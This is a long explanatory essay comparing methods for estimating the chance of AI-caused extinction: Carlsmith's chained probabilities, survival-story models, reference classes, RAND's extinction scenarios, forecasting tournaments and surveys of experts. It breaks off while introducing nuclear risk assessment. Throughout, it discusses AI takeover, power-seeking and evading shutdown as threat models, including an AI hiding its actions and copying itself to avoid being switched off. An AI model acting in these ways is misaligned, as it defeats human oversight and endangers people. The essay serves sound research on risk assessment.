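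A year after writing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*. Greater confidence that the technology will arrive can't explain the whole change, because even if its arrival were certain, the other five probabilities multiply to only 7.9%. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looked for revised probabilities for the individual steps and could not find any. Carlsmith may have changed several of them, or he may have decided that the total was too low.

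Several readers had thought from the start that the estimate was too low, and some blamed the multiplication. People seldom give a single step more than 80% or 90%, so almost any event will look unlikely if it is split into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The error grows when people judge a later step without supposing that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems are already doing great damage by seeking power, humanity has turned out to be worse at controlling them than most people now expect, so further failure should be judged more likely.

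A chain of steps can also miss other routes to the same disaster, which is why the Alignment Newsletter calls the 5% a lower bound. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to asking only whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, and would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. Unlike Carlsmith's calculation, this approach would not count a world as a success if it reached 2070 without a catastrophe but with the problem still unsolved.

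Carlsmith replied that any catastrophe of the kind he studied requires the last three steps to be true, and that the first is easily met. So the steps about incentives and difficulty are the main ones that could be false even if the catastrophe happens, for instance because somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or puts one to use by accident. He doubted that such cases make up more than half of the risk, and he had added only a percentage point or two for them. If they made up exactly half, the 5% would become 10%, so this objection alone can't raise the estimate to 50%. He also argued that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to go wrong. A forecaster in the same discussion agreed, saying that good forecasters often split questions because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. But the longest chain this forecaster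 could remember using had four steps, and it concerned geopolitics, where forecasters eventually learn the answers.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

Instead of listing what has to go wrong, a researcher can list what could go right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

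P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(alignment fails, given neither) × P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed).

The table shows the risk for five imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each safeguard works if the ones before it have failed.

| Outlook | Barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
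| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each safeguard.

Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that a barrier or a ban will keep extremely powerful AI from ever existing must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if it does exist, or the total risk won't be below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75% is too confident depends on how serious the difficulties they raise for alignment and oversight are, and an optimist may find those less serious than they do. The risk they estimate also covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction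 and a loss of meaningful choice, so the moderate optimist's 6% isn't comparable with Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

The model is easy to misuse when the failures have a common cause. Fierce competition between AI companies, for example, would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and each of four safeguards fails 10% of the time in a careful world and 90% of the time in a reckless one. Each safeguard then fails half the time overall, so someone who multiplied the four probabilities would report a risk of 6%. But all four fail in 66% of reckless worlds and in almost no careful ones, so the real risk is 33%.

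The formula also gives 33% if the person using it estimates each safeguard's chance of failure given that the earlier ones have failed. Once one safeguard has failed, the world is probably reckless, so the chance of failure is 82% for the second, 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. Hardly anyone makes these adjustments instinctively. Applying the same correction to Carlsmith's steps would also raise his total.

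The success of one safeguard can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the resulting alarm might have led to a ban that prevented the later disaster.

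There may be more safeguards than the four listed, which would make the true risk lower than the calculated one. Carlsmith's chain has the opposite bias, because any route to disaster it leaves out would make the true risk higher.

### Counting past disasters

Forecasters usually take a set of similar past events, called a reference class, work out how often they happened, and then adjust. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to find events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. The frequency is inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event that kills 10% has a rate of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

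That 0.2% corresponds to a single event since 1500, so the estimate relies heavily on the pattern among smaller disasters. That pattern can't extend to disasters that kill everyone, because it would imply a human extinction every 5,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years.

For extinction, Steinhardt looked at other species. About 34% of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the normal rate would have removed about 4%, and human hunting was probably the main cause outside islands. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolves defences and the predator starves if its prey runs out. Humans differed because they worked together, could always eat something else, and spread to places where animals had no defences against them. Steinhardt thinks AI shares some of the properties that made humans and pathogens so destructive,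 since it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate. He expects it to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. That is at least twice what the median expert in the LEAP survey gave for 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Only the 5% comes from historical data, and the extra 10 points are Steinhardt's own judgement of how unusual AI is. He also notes that none of the many technologies invented so far has caused a catastrophe by his definition.

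In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried many reference classes. The table gives the results over fifty years for those relevant to extinction.

| Reference class | What the percentage measures | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
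| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the reference classes, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff also used classes such as governments and corporations to estimate how much of humanity's present resources such AI would control, and got 5% to 60%. By these estimates, AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world than to kill everyone in it, and the risk of existential catastrophe should lie somewhere between the two ranges.

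The estimate from past inventions depends heavily on how the researcher counts them. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard neutral assumption (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5), under which n inventions without an extinction give an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1). Seven inventions give 6.3% and 81 give 0.6%, so counting "weapons" as one invention gives a higher estimate than counting each type of weapon separately. Any list would also show zero past extinctions, because nobody would be alive to record one.

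Sceptics of the method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with a class that suits its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparisons lead to high or low estimates. People who think of AI as a new intelligent species will be far more worried than people who think of it as one more alleged threat. This helps locate the disagreement, but it doesn't show which comparison is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that AI has no suitable reference class.

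### Testing whether AI could kill everyone

Some researchers have asked whether AI could physically cause human extinction, rather than estimating the probability. Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. He led a small team that published such a study in 2025, which he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

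The team concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Pathogens were closer to being able to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost 100%. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year.

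Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people to maintain it. Vermeer doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to have all four, or to try.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, for example, killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, roughly 0.01%, and the country surrendered. Once in control, the group argued, an AI could cause extinction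 by any method and at any speed. A reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that the Observatory was judging the study by a different one.

The reader and the Observatory both have a point. RAND's isolated survivors are an obstacle for an AI that has to win quickly against people who are fighting back, but much less of an obstacle for one that has already won. The study is therefore evidence about how likely an AI is to succeed if it attacks while humans can still resist. It provides little evidence about the chance of a takeover, or about how often a takeover would eventually end in extinction, which Greenblatt tried to estimate.

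Vermeer also writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the world's customers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops and replace them on farmland, and most of the remaining humans starve.

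This story illustrates the first of five categories, unintended killing. The other four cover killing intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by the AI itself. Any event in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans fits at least one category, and Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by putting each event in the earliest one that fits. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates. Unaligned AI in the usual sense belongs mainly in the last category.

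Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, but anyone who uses their scheme to make an estimate has to add where Carlsmith multiplied. A person who gives each of the five categories a 2% chance must accept a total of 10%, even though each category looks unlikely. Adding can also mislead, as the forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft pointed out, because a list of routes that each seem "not-too-improbable" can make the total seem larger than it is. Vivid stories make this problem worse. Steinhardt warns that most stories are far too specific to be probable, and one with robots on every street from 2027 could prove wrong in a dozen places. If it did, unintended killing would be no less likely as a category, but the reader would have lost the story that made it seem likely.

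### Judging the question as a whole

Many people, including Hinton, arrive at their estimates without a method they could write down. One critic of Carlsmith's draft said that the world looked like the kind of place where AI causes a catastrophe by 2070. If so, a careful study that finds about a 94% chance of no such catastrophe has probably gone wrong. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but did not think it was strong evidence by itself, since one could say of any alleged threat that it would be strange to be so sure humanity will survive it.

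An overall judgement can include considerations that don't fit any step, but two people who disagree about it can't find out where they differ. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% can say which of the six probabilities is wrong, but they can't do that with a gut feeling of 20%.

To compare the two approaches, Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. He also asked them to estimate directly the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents AI with general human-level abilities. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. So splitting the question lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter. Answering both ways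 in one survey probably kept people's numbers close together, but the gap would likely have been larger if the multiple-stage fallacy were as powerful as some critics think.

### When each step is uncertain

The 18.7% estimate uses one average probability for each step. Bates mainly argues that people are very unsure about the steps, and that this uncertainty changes what the total means. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other. There are four equally likely combinations.

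| | Second step 0.1 | Second step 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **First step 0.1** | 1% | 9% |
| **First step 0.9** | 9% | 81% |

The mean risk is 25%, but the median is 9%, and three of the four cases have a risk of 9% or less. Most of the risks are low because a single unlikely step limits the total. If one step has a 10% chance, the total can't be above 10%, even if every other step is certain.

Bates ran 5,000 simulations, picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps in each simulation. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity sees no alien civilisations. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to low values, was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

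That goes too far, because in the example with two steps the geometric mean and the median are both 9%, yet the catastrophe happens a quarter of the time. Anyone who offered bets on it at 9% would lose money. For somebody who has to act without knowing which combination is real, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, and Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. His result is better read as showing that an average like 18.7% may combine many possible worlds where the danger is small with a few where it is enormous. If so, finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable.

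Even this reading assumes that the steps are independent, and Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle" when they aren't. If the two steps in the example are always either both 0.1 or both 0.9, the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Picking answers at random also combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about control, producing sets of beliefs that perhaps none of the 42 respondents held.

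The survey's respondents were most divided over whether AI that had gained the power to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently. The experts put the probability at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. Carlsmith had given 40% to much the same step. On the other steps, the experts' averages were fairly close to those of the whole group.

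## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

Two people estimating the probability of the same outcome by the same deadline can give answers that differ a hundredfold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether argument would narrow such disagreements. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good estimates.

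### Four months of argument

In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director Ezra Karger explains how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their numbers. Next the organisers merged teams from the two groups, and at the end each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and together wrote more than five million words.

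The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. They gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. They also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate answers to questions that would be resolved by then. Because 2100 is too far away for such bonuses to work, they rewarded participants for closely predicting each other's answers to questions about the distant future. The table shows participants' own stated beliefs, which were not rewarded.

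| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The roughly 3% that *The Economics of p(doom)* takes from this tournament is therefore the experts' estimate, which was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The AI experts started at 6% for extinction and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's view. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing, since news about AI safety during those months could have caused it.

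They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. The overestimate does look like a bias. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who fears systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

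The arguments were of mixed quality. Karger remembers experts basing their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters replying that this was one philosopher's opinion, with neither side getting any further. Some participants also complained that their teammates hardly engaged. A better discussion might therefore have brought the two groups closer together.

### The search for a question that would settle it

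The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people it recruited because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The organisers found the 11 concerned participants, all experts, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

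The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement.

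Much of the work went into finding "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet even the best crux would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

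The sceptics' answers about METR help to explain why. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If those numbers are consistent, the absence of such a finding would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, because

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

By their own account, the sceptics were almost certain to learn very little from the question. Even the surprising result would have left them at 1%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. The groups also differed in their best cruxes, which were mostly about alignment research for the concerned participants and about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people who disagree this much probably can't expect any single question to bring them together, because if such a question existed they would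 already disagree less.

They did find that the groups reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the project thought this was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that an argument is probably not a good one if people with a good record of prediction won't raise their estimate from 0.1% even to 1% or 2% after hearing it. That is a serious objection to an estimate of 20%, provided that the superforecasters' good record extends to AI.

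### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examines whether differences in knowledge explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

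The second group knew more AI safety terms. Of all respondents, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

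The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher and would know the terms from work. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could argue that their concern comes from knowing less. Field also gave people a short text to read, either a warning about technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and found no clear effect on their beliefs.

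The audience at Harvard in March 2026 was easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and from a moderator, who raised counterarguments. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

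The people who changed their estimates were mostly newcomers to the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the event, familiarity with the subject had made no significant difference to people's estimates. That fits poorly with Field's explanation, though everyone there had chosen to attend.

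Soares co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Still, about an hour with one speaker moved newcomers more than months of debate moved people with settled views. Perhaps the first good case someone hears has a lasting influence. If so, a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction, but the study included no such talk for comparison.

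### Who joins the field

Worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, which helps explain why the safety leaders' median was 25% while AI researchers in general gave 5% or 10%. The tournament had some of the same problem. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to apply, and 42% of the experts who took part had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection also worked in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the problem to take part. The two groups gave almost identical answers about asteroids and other natural causes of extinction, where there is a long record to consult, so the experts weren't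 gloomy about everything.

Selection can explain why one group's median is higher than another's, but it can't show which group is right, because worried people would also fill the field if the worry were justified. It also doesn't explain why individuals disagree, including the safety leaders, whose estimates range from 5% to 95%.

### How fast AI will change the world

A second explanation is that worried people expect powerful AI sooner. The tournament's experts gave a median date of 2046 for advanced AI, not much earlier than the superforecasters' 2060, and even the later date leaves four decades for something to go wrong before 2100. In a separate question, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AI with general human-level abilities, or a similarly transformative kind, arrives by 2070. That is a large increase,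 but it is still below the experts' 3%, which would presumably also rise on the same assumption.

The groups differed far more about what happens once AI is capable. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, compared with 2–3% from the superforecasters. In the 2023 project, both sides were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, but the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people.

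The two groups disagree much less about the long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This is a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe by 2100, so the groups may still differ about extinction itself. But the similar estimates suggest that many sceptics expect the problem to arrive slowly, which would give people more time to respond, and don't expect humanity to solve it.

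### Money and publicity

A wish to advertise or to attract donations and attention can't explain the overall pattern of extinction warnings, though it may motivate some people. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic when he left. Most of the thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys don't work on safety, and they received the same payment regardless of their answers. The tournament's prizes didn't depend on giving a high estimate either.

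Field's survey even offers slight evidence against the idea that alarm is an industry sales pitch, since industry staff sounded slightly less alarmed than academics. Asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, and engineers who answer a survey may differ from the executives who talk to investors.

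A wish to feel important, as well as money, could bias people's estimates. A commenter on the 2023 project pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster who raises their estimate from 0.1% to 2% loses very little. That is a good reason to check the researchers' arguments with extra care. But people who build AI for a living have a motive to believe it is safe, and nobody has measured which bias is stronger.

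### The form of the question

Part of the disagreement may come from how people are asked for a probability rather than from their views about AI. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. When the same people saw a list of rare events and answered again in the form "1 in X", their median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The two groups in the tournament differed only by a factor of eight.

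Examples of familiar risks can make a second answer more accurate. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

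However, when the institute later removed the rarest events from the survey's list, several people simply picked the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a specific number such as 1 in 30 million. Their original 2% may have meant much the same. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

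This is good reason to distrust small percentages from people who rarely use them. It may not explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, since both answered the same question in the same form. Superforecasters are more used to numbers below 1%, which could account for some of the gap. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts may have stayed closer to those. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the list of rare events on either group. The 22 people in the 2023 project spent weeks thinking about their numbers and still ended up more than a hundredfold apart, so the form of the question can't be the main cause of their disagreement.

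### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
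| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. They are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so the combined ratio may be closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1.

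Although the experts did better on some questions, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts show a similar pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and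 the companies passed that by July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd did not do much better on mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. But "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in its survey was nearly exact for one very hard mathematics test (40% against an actual 40.7%), though 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. Some of those who expected the fastest progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had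 run at about 65% of the speed predicted in their own scenario, in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. This matters because the superforecasters and the experts disagreed most about how quickly a capable AI would change the world. The superforecasters have done badly at predicting how capable AI would become, but their view that the economy would respond slowly has held up so far. Two years of mild effects can't rule out a sudden change later, however.

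### From accuracy on progress to accuracy on extinction

A good record of predicting AI progress is evidence about the first step of Carlsmith's calculation, whether powerful systems will be possible and affordable. It is little evidence about whether those systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. The superforecasters' mistakes are therefore a reason to move their estimate towards the 1% they gave on the assumption that AI with human-level abilities arrives by 2070, but not a reason to adopt someone else's estimate of 20%.

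The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest. This test could not have revealed much, because people who disagreed about the risk had made similar short-term forecasts. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

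Extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check them, and survival is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After one year of survival, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to 49.8%. After ten years, it would be about 47.5%.

AI forecasting systems have the same difficulty. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill fades on other kinds of questions.

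## How do nuclear engineers arrive at the probability of an accident?

When the US government began a major study of reactor accidents in 1972, no commercial power plant in the country had ever had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Nuclear engineers therefore couldn't calculate an accident rate from past cases, just as AI researchers can't for extinction. The engineers used probabilistic risk assessment, which involves splitting an accident into failures of pumps, valves and people that happen often enough to count, then calculating how often those failures would combine. Stuart Russell and others compare figures of this kind with estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, so it matters how much evidence supports the nuclear figures.

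### From a failed part to a melted core

A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel in its core melts. The fuel can melt even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive atoms in it keep producing heat, at first a few percent of what the reactor makes at full power. Pumps have to keep water flowing past the fuel, and most of them need electricity. Engineers therefore concentrate on the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor per year that the fuel overheats and is badly damaged.

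Nuclear engineers first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches at every safety system, depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with either the fuel safely cooled or the core damaged.

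The probabilities at the branches usually come from fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a system to the smaller failures that could cause it. These are connected by "and" or "or". Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves side by side, where the flow stops only if the first *and* the second close by mistake. If the two failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. A backup generator fails to supply power if it doesn't start *or* breaks while running *or* is out of service for repairs. Engineers can add small probabilities joined by "or", so chances of 1%, 0.6% and 0.4% would give a total of 2%.

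The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first full assessment of this kind. Its fault trees used data on failures of pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. With these data, the team could estimate how often a whole safety system would fail even if no such system had ever failed. To get the probability of core damage, engineers multiply the probabilities along each sequence of events and add up the results for all the sequences that end in core damage. A complete assessment also estimates how much radioactivity would escape and, from weather and population data, how many people it would harm.

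A real plant has too many possible sequences of events to analyse them all, perhaps billions according to Lewis and colleagues, so engineers have to decide which to leave out. Yes-or-no branches also describe some failures poorly, since a valve can leak and a fire can be small or large.

### One sequence with numbers

Suppose a plant has two backup generators. The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real plant. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

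| Step | Chance | Frequency of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | once in 20 years | 1 in 20 reactor-years |
| The first generator fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The second generator fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |

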